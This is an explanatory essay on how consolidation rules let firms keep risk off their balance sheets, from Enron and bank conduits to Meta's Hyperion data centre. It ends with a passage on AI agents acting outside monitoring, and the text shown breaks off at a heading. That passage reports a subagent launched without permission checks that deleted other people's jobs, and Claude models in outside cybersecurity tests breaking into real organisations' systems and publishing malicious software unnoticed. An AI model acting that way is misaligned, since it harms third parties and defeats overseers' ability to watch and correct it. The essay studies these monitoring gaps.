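This test did not apply to one large group of entities, called qualifying SPEs. A qualifying SPE, usually a trust, held financial assets such as mortgages and did little except collect payments and pass them to investors. Its founding documents had to set out in advance what it could do, and it had to be clearly separate from the company that had sold it the assets. FIN 46(R) exempted the seller from consolidating it. Other parties were generally exempt too, unless they could dissolve the entity on their own or change it so that it no longer qualified.

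The theory was that nobody controls an entity when there are no decisions left to make. This works well enough while borrowers pay on time. When they stop, someone has to decide whether to grant more time, change the terms or sell the house, and that decision may determine most of what the investors get back.

FASB abolished the category in 2009. The disclosure rules it deleted that year had already pointed to the weakness in the theory. They required certain sponsors and servicers of these entities to consider both their written commitments to provide support and unwritten arrangements customary in similar relationships.

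### The power-and-economics test

Since 2009, the primary beneficiary has been the party with the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance. That party must also have an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE. Several parties may have a significant stake, but at most one should have the power.

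In the example, the sponsor chooses the assets and arranges the borrowing, so it has the power. It could lose 6 if the assets fall to 80 and 26 if they fall to 60, which is potentially significant for an entity with assets of 100, so it must consolidate. The noteholder still bears 55% of the expected losses in the first version, but it doesn't consolidate because it has no power. The sponsor can no longer change the result by shifting a few points of probability or adjusting the size of the note.

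FASB works through a similar case, an entity that buys three-year assets with money borrowed for three months. Outsiders supply all the funding, 98% as short-term debt and 2% as notes that take the first losses. The sponsor covers the next losses, up to 5% of the assets, and promises cash if the short-term debt can't be renewed. It also approves every asset and chooses how the entity borrows. The sponsor consolidates the entity even though it supplied none of the funding.

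Power counts even if its holder has never used it. In another of FASB's cases, an entity holds commercial mortgages funded by 94 parts bonds and 6 parts equity. One firm collects the monthly payments, and a second, which owns the equity, takes over any loan that goes into default. Although the second firm may have nothing to do for years, it decides what happens to the bad loans, so it has the power and consolidates the entity. This reverses the logic of the qualifying SPE, because the test now gives most weight to the decisions needed when routine operation fails.

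The stake can also be unwritten. FASB describes a sponsor that manages an investment vehicle funded 94 percent by short-term debt and 6 percent by outsiders' equity. The sponsor has given no guarantee, but it concludes that it has an implicit responsibility to make sure the vehicle works as intended, partly because a failure would damage its reputation. FASB counts that responsibility, along with the sponsor's performance fee, as a potentially significant stake. This is sensible in principle, but the evidence is the sponsor's own view of what it would do in a crisis, and a sponsor that would rather not consolidate has a reason to say it would not support the vehicle.

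The 2009 test is harder to get around by adjusting the numbers than the 2003 test, but it relies much more on judgement, partly because it sets no numerical threshold for "potentially significant". A sponsor might also try to give the power, on paper, to somebody else. FASB's main defence against this is that a company whose economic stake is far larger than its stated power should re-examine how much power it really has. Helping to design an entity doesn't by itself make a company the primary beneficiary, but it suggests that the company had the chance to set the entity up in its own favour.

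### Employees, affiliates and friends

A company could get around either half of the test by placing its power or its stake with someone friendly. The rules therefore cover related parties, such as affiliates, and "de facto agents", people or firms likely to act for the company whatever their formal position. De facto agents include the company's officers, directors and employees, anyone who received their stake from the company as a gift or loan, and a firm that can't finance itself without the company's support. They can also include close business associates and parties that need the company's permission to sell their stake.

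Under these rules, Kopper would have been Enron's de facto agent from the start because he was its employee. Enron might still have disputed who made Chewco's decisions, but it couldn't have assessed its guarantee as though he were an independent owner.

At first the rules treated a related party's whole stake as the company's own. In 2015 FASB changed this so that the party with power over the VIE generally counts only a proportionate share of that stake. If that party owns 20% of an affiliate, and the affiliate owns 40% of the VIE, it counts 8%. If its employees own 30% of the VIE, it counts 10% if it lent them a third of the money, and nothing if they paid for the whole stake themselves.

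Under the 2009 rules, if one member of a related group had the power and another had the stake, the member most closely associated with the VIE had to consolidate it. The 2015 changes limited this rule to cases where related parties share power, or where the decision maker and the party with the stake are under common control, as two subsidiaries of one parent are. Otherwise, a related party with a stake has to consolidate the VIE only if it acts almost entirely on that party's behalf.

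Suppose an employee runs the entity in the example without owning any of it, while the sponsor holds only the guarantee. The sponsor must consolidate the entity if it serves the sponsor alone, but might avoid consolidating it if it serves five unrelated clients, unless the accountants conclude that the employee's power was really the sponsor's. The narrower rule spares companies from consolidating entities they have little to do with, but it also leaves more room for arrangements like this. Its scope is not entirely clear, because the rulebook uses "common control" throughout without defining it. Bloomberg Tax's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Thorny ‘Common Control’ Definition* (2026) reports that FASB began a project in January 2026 to define the term.

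A VIE can own another VIE. If company C must consolidate entity A, and A must consolidate entity B, then B's assets and debts appear in C's accounts as well. Adding a layer doesn't move anything off C's balance sheet as long as each entity must consolidate the one below it. This will matter for subagents that start subagents.

### Removing a manager, and sharing power

The rule for VIEs ignores a right to dismiss the manager unless one party, together with its related parties and de facto agents, can use it alone. In FASB's example, an entity is funded by 90 of top-rated debt, 6 of lower-rated debt and 4 of equity. The manager owns 35% of the equity, or 1.4 for every 100 of assets, and earns a performance fee. The holders of the top-rated debt can dismiss the manager by a simple majority vote, without giving a reason. Because there are many holders and none can do this alone, the manager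 consolidates all 100.

This looks harsh on a manager with 1.4 at stake, but scattered investors rarely organise a vote until things have gone badly wrong, and a right that nobody is likely to use is a poor reason to leave an entity off the balance sheet. The rules also soften the effect by requiring the company to show separately any assets that can be used only to pay the VIE's own debts, and any debts whose lenders have no claim on the company itself.

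Likewise, one party's veto over the most important decisions can prevent another party from having power. Lesser rights only protect their holder. In another of FASB's cases, a lender can seize a furniture shop's assets if the shop's finances deteriorate badly, but the furniture manufacturer that runs the shop and guarantees its debt still consolidates it.

Limited partnerships, in which a general partner manages and limited partners mostly just invest, have had a different rule since 2015. If a simple majority of the limited partners, or fewer, can actually remove the general partner, FASB treats the investors as having power, and the partnership isn't a VIE on that ground. Suppose removal takes 66.6% of the votes. A partnership with three limited partners holding a third each passes, because any two of them have 66.7%. A partnership whose limited partners hold 45%, 30% and 25% fails, because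 the two smaller ones have a majority of 55% but still can't remove the general partner. LJM2 would almost certainly have failed too, because its many investors always needed at least two-thirds of the votes to remove Fastow.

Unrelated parties share power only if each must consent to the decisions that matter most, and in that case nobody is the primary beneficiary. If they each direct part of the same kind of work without needing one another's consent, a party that directs most of it has the power. If they direct different kinds of work, the party whose work matters most has the power.

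JEDI would probably have qualified while CalPERS was Enron's partner. Even if it had been a VIE, neither partner would have consolidated it, so its debts would have stayed off both balance sheets. That seems fair as long as each partner can refuse what the other proposes. Lenders to Enron would still have wanted to know about JEDI. The disclosure rules partly meet that need, because anyone with a variable interest in a VIE who doesn't consolidate it must report the most they could lose, or say that they can't work it out.

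### Managers' fees

A fund manager has power over the fund, so whether the manager must consolidate it often depends on whether the manager's fees count as a stake. Under the 2009 rules, a fee was excluded only if it met six conditions, one of which was that it be insignificant compared with the fund's expected performance. An ordinary share of the profits could fail that condition, and the manager might then have to include all of the fund's client money on its own balance sheet.

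In 2015, FASB cut the conditions to three (Update 2015-02). The fee must be fair pay for the work, its terms must be customary between independent parties, and the manager must have no other interest that carries more than an insignificant share of the fund's expected losses or gains. A manager who meets all three has no variable interest, and the procedure stops at the first step. A manager who also owns a meaningful part of the fund does have a variable interest. Accountants still leave the fee out when they assess whether the manager's stake is potentially significant, but the manager may have to consolidate because of the investment.

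Fees that depart from normal terms still count as a stake in the entity. FASB gives the example of a company barred by foreign-investment laws from owning shares in an online business. The company's senior managers own the shares instead, and the company collects the business's entire net income as a "service fee". Nobody would agree to that fee at arm's length, so it counts as a stake, and the company consolidates the business despite owning none of its shares.

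The change makes sense for ordinary fund managers, because the money they manage belongs to their clients. Its weakness is that it relies on what is customary. A fee can't fail on size alone, and a fee for a new kind of service doesn't automatically fail just because nothing comparable exists. Enron's vehicles were also new, so there would have been little to compare them with.

Payment for bearing losses, including payment for a guarantee, always counts as a stake in the entity. In the worked example, the sponsor therefore consolidates even if its management fee is reasonable. If the sponsor drops the guarantee, keeps a fee on market terms and has no unwritten obligation to help, it still has power over the entity but no longer has a stake in it. Nobody then consolidates, because the rules require both power and a stake, and the noteholder has only a stake.

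### When the answer changes

A company decides whether an entity is a VIE when it first becomes involved with the entity, and reconsiders only after certain events. FASB's list includes contract changes that affect the equity at risk, and the return of equity to its owners in a way that exposes someone else to losses. It also includes cases where the entity adds activities or assets that increase its expected losses, where it receives new equity or its risk falls, and where the equity investors lose power.

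At least two of these would have applied to the Raptors. After the first Raptor's early payment to LJM2, Enron would have had to ask whether LJM2's money was still at risk, regardless of what the accountants called the payment. New hedges beyond those originally planned would also have required a new assessment, whatever the date on the paperwork.

Losses alone don't turn an entity into a VIE, even if they wipe out its equity. The rationale is that the test concerns the entity's design, and a well-funded business that has a terrible year was still well funded at the start. But this means the risk can move to lenders and guarantors without anyone having to repeat this part of the test.

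Under the 2003 rules, a company reconsidered who a VIE's primary beneficiary was mainly when contracts changed or stakes changed hands. FASB deleted the list of events that triggered this review in 2009, and a company must now keep its answer up to date. It must explain why if it starts or stops consolidating a VIE. It must also disclose any support it gave a VIE that no contract required, and its reasons for giving it.

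### The international rule

Companies in the European Union and many other places follow a different standard, IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2011. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity's main activities, is exposed to or has rights to returns that vary with the entity's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns. The test is close to the American one, and the sponsor in the worked example would almost certainly consolidate under both. But IFRS 10 applies one test to every entity, so companies don't first have to decide whether an entity is a VIE. It also addresses more directly whether a manager is acting for itself or for other people. A right to remove the manager carries limited weight under IFRS 10 if many investors would have to act together to use it, whereas it carries none under the American rule for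 VIEs. IFRS 10 also counts ordinary market fees as part of the manager's exposure, while the American test leaves them out.

FASB may eventually move to a single test too. It has dropped a plan to reorganise its consolidation guidance and asked its staff to research one model for all entities, according to CFO Dive. In January 2026 it decided to research possible gaps in the rules further. That May, one of its advisory committees discussed companies' difficulties in applying the rules, especially the VIE model, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of PMAC's May 14 Meeting* (2026).

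## Did the new consolidation rules stop risk from moving off the books?

Outside banking, the 2003 test made companies report a good deal of debt that they had kept off their balance sheets. Around 2004, CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reviewed 300 quarterly reports and found companies reporting many assets and debts that, by common sense, had long been theirs. Sempra Energy, the parent of San Diego's gas and electricity utility, brought a $630 million lease arrangement onto its balance sheet, and its controller agreed that it belonged there.

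The test also covered some arrangements it probably shouldn't have. Hovnanian, a housebuilder, had $27.4 million at risk in deposits on land it had an option to buy, but it had to report almost nine times that amount on its balance sheet. Sempra found seven small power plants that it might have to consolidate because it bought so much of their output. According to the controller, utilities that asked such plants for their accounts either got no reply or were told to go to hell. Sempra avoided consolidating the plants under the exemption for missing information.

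Banks had far more at stake, and most of them redesigned their vehicles so that somebody else would have to consolidate.

### Why banks wanted conduits

A conduit is an SPE that a bank runs to finance assets such as unpaid invoices, car loans and mortgage securities. It pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt that usually falls due within 30 days. The assets often last three to five years, so the conduit has to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers are mostly money market funds with cash to invest for a few weeks. They regard the paper as safe because the bank promises to pay if the conduit can't.

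Banks used conduits mostly because they saved capital. Regulators typically required banks to fund 8% of their assets with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Assets in a conduit needed little or no capital. The publication CFO put Citigroup's conduit assets in 2003 at $55 billion, so bringing them all back onto its balance sheet could have tied up about $4.4 billion of its capital.

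Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, estimated what this saving was worth. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, avoiding an 8% capital requirement saves 0.08 × 5% = 0.4% of the assets each year. The two banks whose conduit revenues they cite earned only about 0.1% a year on those assets. If the banks had held ordinary capital against them, the conduits would have lost about 0.3% a year, and presumably few banks would have run them. The sample is only two banks, but the saving was about four times their conduit revenue.

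### Selling the expected losses

Banks tried several ways around the 2003 test. A few reportedly tried to pool their conduits in a joint venture, so that no bank would bear a majority of the losses and none would have to consolidate. But this would have exposed each bank to its competitors' customers.

Expected-loss notes became a popular way for banks to avoid consolidation. The bank sold an outside investor a note that took the conduit's first losses and was just large enough to cover most of the expected losses. The investor then became the primary beneficiary, while the bank kept running the conduit, collecting fees and guaranteeing the commercial paper. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* described the plan as making hedge funds consolidate the deal.

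Suppose a conduit holds assets of $10 billion. In the bank's model, they have a 10% chance of losing $50 million, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion in a crash, and otherwise lose nothing. The average loss is $5 million + $1 million = $6 million. An investor buys a $50 million note and bears the first $50 million of any loss. The investor's average loss is (0.1 × 50) + (0.001 × 50) = $5.05 million, or 84% of the total, so the investor must consolidate the conduit, even though the bank would bear $950 million of the $1 billion loss in a crash. (The official calculation measures shortfalls from the average instead of from zero, which changes the figures slightly.)

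The bank would have to consolidate only if the chance of a crash in its model was above about 0.56%, or one in 180. Mellon Financial's $1.2 billion conduit had never come close to a loss in 12 years, so the natural estimate of its expected losses was zero. "Clearly zero wasn't going to cut it with the accountants," the conduit's manager told CFO magazine. His team assumed that any asset whose credit rating fell would default, simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses, and estimated expected losses at less than 0.1% of assets, which satisfied the auditors.

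This was cheap. In CFO's example, a conduit with expected losses of 0.2% of its assets sells a note for that amount and pays the investor 25% a year. The payments cost 0.05% of the assets a year, or $50,000 on $100 million. By Acharya and colleagues' estimate, avoiding the capital requirement on the same assets was worth about $400,000.

SunTrust, an American bank, sold one of these notes in March 2004 and stopped consolidating its conduit, Three Pillars. Acharya and Ryan (2016), in *Banks' Financial Reporting and Financial System Stability*, report that at the end of 2007 the note stood at $20 million, while the conduit had $5.3 billion in assets. In the last three months of that year, SunTrust, under its guarantee, bought assets from the conduit and lost $144.8 million on them, more than seven times the size of the note. SunTrust still kept Three Pillars off its balance sheet until January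 2010.

If an AI developer exempted low-risk subagents from monitoring and did the risk scoring itself, it would have much the same freedom as a bank that chooses its own probabilities.

### The accounting rule and the capital rule

Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, tracked the volume of asset-backed commercial paper across the conduit market as FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule came in. They found that volume began to fall when FASB first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks were sponsoring less. These banks had also entered costly restructurings to avoid consolidation.

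Acharya and colleagues, drawing on Bens and Monahan's work, count 13 banks that reported restructuring their conduits to avoid consolidating them, including almost every American bank with a large conduit business. Bank of America's largest conduit issued notes in October 2003, which took $8 billion off the bank's balance sheet. By 2004 the bank had $45.4 billion in conduits that it didn't consolidate and $7.7 billion in conduits that it did.

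The restructurings are hard to explain without the accounting rule. The fall in volume is weaker evidence of the rule's effect, because bank regulators were considering higher capital requirements for conduit guarantees around the same time. In July 2004 the regulators decided that banks would hold about a tenth of the usual capital against their most common type of guarantee, and could leave a conduit's assets out of their main capital ratio even if the accounting rule required them to consolidate the conduit. The American market then grew quickly again, and outstanding paper rose from $650 billion at the start of 2004 to $1.3 trillion by July 2007.

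American banks still had a reason to sell expected-loss notes, because a second ratio, of capital to total assets, did depend on which assets were in their accounts. Europe is a cleaner comparison. Banks there had to consolidate their conduits when they adopted international accounting standards, but most of their regulators didn't demand more capital for this, and the banks kept sponsoring conduits. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and Acharya and colleagues found no bank in either country that sponsored a conduit.

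Evidence from two countries can't settle the question, but Acharya and Ryan surveyed the research more widely and also concluded that banks seem to respond more to capital rules than to accounting standards. Consolidation mattered to banks largely because it affected how much capital regulators required them to hold.

### How the losses came back

Most conduits had a liquidity guarantee, under which the bank repaid maturing paper unless the conduit's assets were in default. In theory, investors would bear the loss if the assets went bad, and the bank would cover only a temporary shortage of cash. Regulators therefore treated the guarantee as carrying little credit risk.

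In practice, investors could nearly always get out before the assets officially defaulted. The contracts typically defined default as a fall in the assets' credit rating below a set grade, or a rise in late payments above a set level, and both usually move slowly. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. An investor who read bad news could decline to buy new paper and collect full repayment from the bank when the existing paper matured.

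On 9 August 2007 BNP Paribas, a French bank, stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the main American overnight rate. Investors stopped renewing, and the American market for conduits' paper shrank from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion by December. Banks had to buy assets from their conduits at full price or find the cash some other way.

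Some banks had guaranteed more than they could comfortably absorb. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90.9 billion. Conduits run by ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had $68.6 billion outstanding, against core capital of $31.2 billion.

Acharya and colleagues then checked whether the investors who held the paper that July eventually got their money back, and found that it depended on the type of guarantee.

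| Guarantee | Paper outstanding in July 2007 ($bn) | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: the sponsor pays whatever happens to the assets | 204.2 | 0% |
| Liquidity: the sponsor pays unless the assets are in default | 844.0 | 0% |
| Extendible: the conduit may delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 243.1 | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle: other debt has no guarantee | 104.1 | 16.6% |
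| All | 1,395.5 | 2.5% |

A structured investment vehicle, or SIV, was a conduit that also issued longer-term notes without a guarantee from its sponsor. Conduits with the two weaker guarantees had more trouble selling new commercial paper once the run began, which suggests that investors had already been relying on the banks.

Nobody has published the true loss rates on conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed two. If the assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and investors in the commercial paper lost about $2 billion. If they lost 15%, sponsors lost $204 billion and investors $5 billion. State Street, the one bank they found that disclosed enough to check, lost about 23% on its conduit assets. They applied the same loss rate to every conduit and assigned investors a share only where the paper defaulted, so the split between banks and investors follows from the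 default figures and isn't separate evidence. They counted only commercial paper, which leaves out roughly $400 billion of longer-term notes issued by SIVs, whose holders had much less protection.

Share prices give some independent support. Over the three days around 9 August, shares of a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity fell 1.1 percentage points more than those of a similar bank with no conduits. Conduits made no detectable difference to share prices in any of the previous seven months. The August effect was small, possibly because investors did not yet understand how much the banks had guaranteed.

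### Support that no contract required

Almost all of these losses reached the banks through written guarantees, as SunTrust's did. An accountant who read the contracts in 2006 and asked what would happen in a crash could have predicted them. But much of the debt issued by Citigroup's SIVs had no such guarantee.

In December 2007 Citigroup announced that it would support seven SIVs it managed and take them onto its balance sheet. By then they held $49 billion of assets. Citigroup's contracts didn't require this support, but the SIVs were struggling to refinance, rating agencies were considering downgrades, and a default would have damaged Citigroup's standing with the investors it relied on for its own funding. Its loss was a fraction of the $49 billion it took responsibility for.

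The accounting rules of the time addressed such rescues. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), a technical paper written two months into the run, lists the factors accountants should consider when a sponsor goes beyond its contracts. They include whether the sponsor has an economic incentive to act as guarantor, whether similar support has been given before, and whether giving it would be illegal or a conflict of interest. The paper also warned sponsors against dismissing that summer's events as a fluke. When they next had to recalculate expected losses, they had to use the market's view of the risk even if they disagreed with it.

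This advice was sensible but would have been hard to apply before August 2007. No SIV had yet needed its sponsor to rescue it, so a sponsor could truthfully have said that it had never done so.

### What the 2009 rules brought back

The power-and-economics test and the abolition of qualifying SPEs took effect at the start of 2010. Expected-loss notes no longer helped sponsors avoid consolidation, because the new test didn't depend on who held most of the expected losses. According to Acharya and Ryan, sponsors had to consolidate essentially all of their conduits. Bank regulators decided to count the newly consolidated assets in full when they set capital requirements, and in March 2010 they ended the special treatment for conduits.

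Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018), in *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval and Sale*, estimate that American banks brought $811 billion onto their balance sheets, or 5.6% of all bank assets. Only about a tenth of this was in conduits, and most of the rest was in trusts holding credit-card debt. The estimate assumes that banks had consolidated no such entities before 2010, so it is slightly too high.

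Dou and colleagues then studied how the change affected mortgage lending, using a sample of 4.7 million applications to 973 banks between 2005 and 2014. Only 33 of the banks had to consolidate anything, but those 33 held more than half of the industry's assets. The researchers compared how each bank's decisions changed after 2010 with how much it had consolidated. They used individual applications because a fall in total lending could simply reflect lower demand for loans, while a fall in the share of applications a bank approves is more likely to reflect a change in the bank's own behavior.

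A bank that consolidated entities worth 10% of its other assets cut its approval rate by 3.8% and raised the share of new mortgages it sold by 11.1%. At a bank with entities of the same size that stayed off the balance sheet, approvals barely changed and sales fell slightly. This difference makes it less likely that securitisation itself (packaging loans for sale to investors) explains the result.

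Together, these changes reduced the mortgages on the consolidating bank's balance sheet by 3.15% of its total assets. Lower approvals accounted for 0.55 points, and the other 2.6 came from selling more mortgages to other institutions, including lenders and investment vehicles with lighter capital rules. Unlike the conduits, these sales moved most of the risk out of the banks, but it stayed in the financial system, where bank regulators had less control over it.

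The financial crisis, rather than the accounting change, could explain why these banks behaved differently. To check, Dou and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the rules had taken effect in 2008, and found no link between a bank's later consolidation and its lending in 2008 and 2009. This is evidence against the crisis explanation, but it can't rule out the effects of other regulations on large banks after 2010. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the accounting rule from that of the capital requirement that came with it. The effects were larger at banks whose capital ratios fell most, which suggests that capital again accounted for much of the change.

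Dou and colleagues also summarise studies that offer evidence of both benefits and new ways to avoid consolidation. Oz found that the gap between buying and selling prices for securitising banks' shares narrowed, a sign that investors had less reason to fear that others were better informed. Tian and Zhang found that eight banks that securitised credit-card debt cut this lending but improved its quality. Bonsall and colleagues found that banks became more likely to sell the right to service mortgages, which means collecting payments and dealing with borrowers who fall behind. Power over a mortgage trust often lies in the decisions about bad loans, so selling the servicing can keep the trust off a bank's balance sheet, although the bank does give up those decisions.

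### Would the bank step in anyway?

The 2009 test still left some entities off banks' balance sheets, and a bank might rescue one of them as Citigroup had rescued its SIVs. Bank regulators addressed this separately through the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. In October 2017 the committee issued guidelines on step-in risk, the risk that a bank will support a troubled entity when no contract requires it to, or by more than a contract requires. The current version is the committee's *Step-in risk* (2026).

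A bank starts by listing the unconsolidated entities that it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise exposed to. It can drop those too small to affect its capital or its cash, but it has to judge similar entities together, because rescuing one fund may commit it to rescuing others like it. It can also drop a type of entity if the law clearly forbids a rescue. A contract saying that the bank owes nothing isn't enough, because in the crisis that began in 2007 some banks rescued entities they had no contractual duty to support.

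The bank then checks the remaining entities against a set of indicators. Some resemble the accounting test but are easier to meet. For example, significant influence over an entity counts, even without control. Others are signs that outsiders expect the bank to help, such as investors accepting a lower return than the entity's assets would justify, or a rating agency giving the entity a better rating because of its connection with the bank. Another indicator is whether the entity holds long-term assets and borrows short-term, since its creditors then have a reason to rush to get their money out. Citigroup's SIVs would have met several of these indicators well before they needed help.

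When the bank finds a risk, it estimates what a rescue would cost, decides how to respond and reports to its supervisor, who can challenge its conclusions. The guidelines impose no automatic capital charge. This is probably the right choice because the risk is so hard to measure, but it means the bank is again predicting its own behaviour, with the supervisor as the main check on optimistic predictions.

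Considering what investors expect seems the most useful idea here, because it doesn't depend on the sponsor's honesty. Similarly, when a company's AI agent hands work to another firm's agent, its customers may expect the company to fix mistakes, whatever its contract with the other firm says.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The Basel guidelines apply only to banks. The most closely watched off-balance-sheet vehicle of 2026 belongs to a technology company.

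Meta is building a very large data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana. Under a deal it announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of the venture that holds the site, and Meta owns 20%. Beignet Investor, an SPE on Blue Owl's side, raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds. Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished buildings. Its first leases last only four years, and it can choose whether to extend them.

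Lenders would be unlikely to finance a data centre for decades based only on a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, it may have to pay the venture. To use invented figures, if the guarantee were $20 billion and the site were worth $12 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe up to $8 billion.

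Meta does not consolidate the venture. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital markets magazine, quotes Meta's explanation from its annual report that it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. Meta's exposure to losses, the other half of the test, isn't really in dispute. Meta puts its maximum exposure over the life of the deal at $45.95 billion, well above the value of the bonds.

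There is a reasonable case for Meta's position. A large stake alone doesn't require consolidation, and the site's eventual earnings may depend mostly on the choice, when a tenant leaves, between finding another, selling the buildings and refinancing the debt. If Blue Owl makes that choice, it has the power, much as the firm handling bad loans does in a mortgage trust. Meta has also disclosed its exposure, as a maximum rather than a forecast, more clearly than Enron did to its shareholders.

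But Meta manages the construction and decides every few years whether the venture keeps its only tenant. That decision could affect the site's value more than anything the owner does. Meta's defenders can reply that a tenant deciding whether to renew is exercising its rights under a lease, not directing the venture. Under FASB's guidance, though, a company should also look harder at its power when its stake is far larger than the power it says it has, and $45.95 billion is a large exposure to a venture that somebody else runs. Meta's answer is defensible under the test as written, but less convincing as a description of who bears the risk.

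Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision and gave the accounts a clean opinion, but marked the decision as a critical audit matter. American auditors must give this label to material items that required especially difficult judgement. EY said it was "especially challenging" to assess which activities matter most and whether Meta directs them. IFR takes the label as a sign that the decision was borderline, which may be true, but a judgement can be hard to audit without being close. IFR's stronger point is that another auditor might decide differently, so other companies can't count on copying the deal.

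The critics have different complaints. IFR argues that Meta still carries the risk. Moody's, a rating agency that didn't rate the bonds, made a similar criticism in February 2026, saying that the largest data-centre companies' disclosures may not show their full liabilities. According to CFO Dive, The New York Times raised the opposite possibility, that smaller firms and SPEs will be left with the losses if the technology giants need less computing power than expected. Both could happen in the same deal. Meta would cover a fall in the site's value up to the limit of its guarantee, and the bondholders and Blue Owl's funds would bear any further loss.

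The bonds' pricing suggests that investors were unsure too. According to IFR, the bonds paid more interest than Meta's own debt, and their price rose by about 10 points when trading began. Buyers may have first demanded extra interest because they had no direct claim on Meta, then decided that Meta would probably make sure they were repaid.

### The 2026 review

FASB is researching both the data centres and the test, but so far it has not proposed new rules. Its chair, Rich Jones, has added a project on data centres, their financing and the related contracts, according to CFO Dive. The project also covers private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) and may identify improvements to the standards. Deloitte's summary, *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC's May 28 Meeting* (2026), shows that FASB's investor advisers discussed both subjects in May and planned to meet again on 12 November.

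A narrow rule about data centres might only require clearer disclosure of guarantees like Meta's. Whether Meta should consolidate Hyperion depends on what counts as power, and redefining that would mean changing the general test for every fund manager, bank and franchise that relies on it. Unless FASB moves unusually fast, Meta will apply the existing test again in its 2026 accounts. Its answer could change even without a new rule, because the activities that matter most during construction may not be the ones that matter most once the data centre is running.

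## What have AI agents done outside the monitored boundary, and why?

Investors mostly found out what off-balance-sheet entities could do after losing money, and overseers of AI agents have often found out what agents could do only after something went wrong. The main public cases all date from 2026, and most of the details come from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, describing their own failures. Outsiders can't tell how many similar cases went unreported or unnoticed.

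### The deleted jobs

In the simplest case, which Anthropic describes in section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report, a subagent deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to rud.is, the incident began with an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off. No monitor covered the subagents either.

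People found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic suspects the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake. That is plausible, since cleaning up jobs is routine on a shared cluster and it's easy to select too many. But the subagent might also have deleted other people's jobs to free up computing power for its own work, and without a monitoring record nobody can rule this out. The cluster presumably shows which jobs vanished and when, but it wouldn't show what the subagent had read beforehand or what reasons it wrote down. It's also hard to establish what the other subagents did, or whether earlier runs under the same instructions had gone wrong without visibly breaking anything.

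There is much better evidence about the monitoring gap than about the deletion. The gap came from configuration, because people had left the employee's use unlogged and the old instructions in place. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks. But according to a passage that thezvi quotes, its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

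The case would matter even if it had an innocent explanation. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, but thezvi reports an objection from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that a model can cause harm just by starting subagents carelessly.

Configuration errors can also last a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrongly applied setting removed the filters against dangerous biology from the conversations of about 50,000 outside workers who were rating Anthropic's models. According to rud.is, the setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. The discovery led Anthropic to correct an earlier risk rating. This case involved people using a model rather than agents acting alone, but like the employee's unlogged account, the error removed both the safeguard and the evidence that it was missing.

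### Break-ins during an outside firm's tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The six runs involved three organisations.

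The runs took place in an environment built by Irregular, a firm that helps Anthropic test its models. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm knew.

In four of the runs, the model attacked the same real company, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

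The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic found all six on 24 July, the day after it started looking. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of transcripts its search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. According to Anthropic, this review found no further cases as serious as the first four.

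One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the transcript, because too little was being monitored. Anthropic concedes that its work on monitoring had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. thezvi reasonably cites the delay as evidence against Anthropic's broader argument that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly.

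Each incident involved a single agent working alone, so the important handover was between companies. Either firm could have checked the connection before the tests or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. That seems right, since it had supplied models without their usual safeguards against misuse. It now asks outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed before every evaluation.

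### What the models made of the evidence

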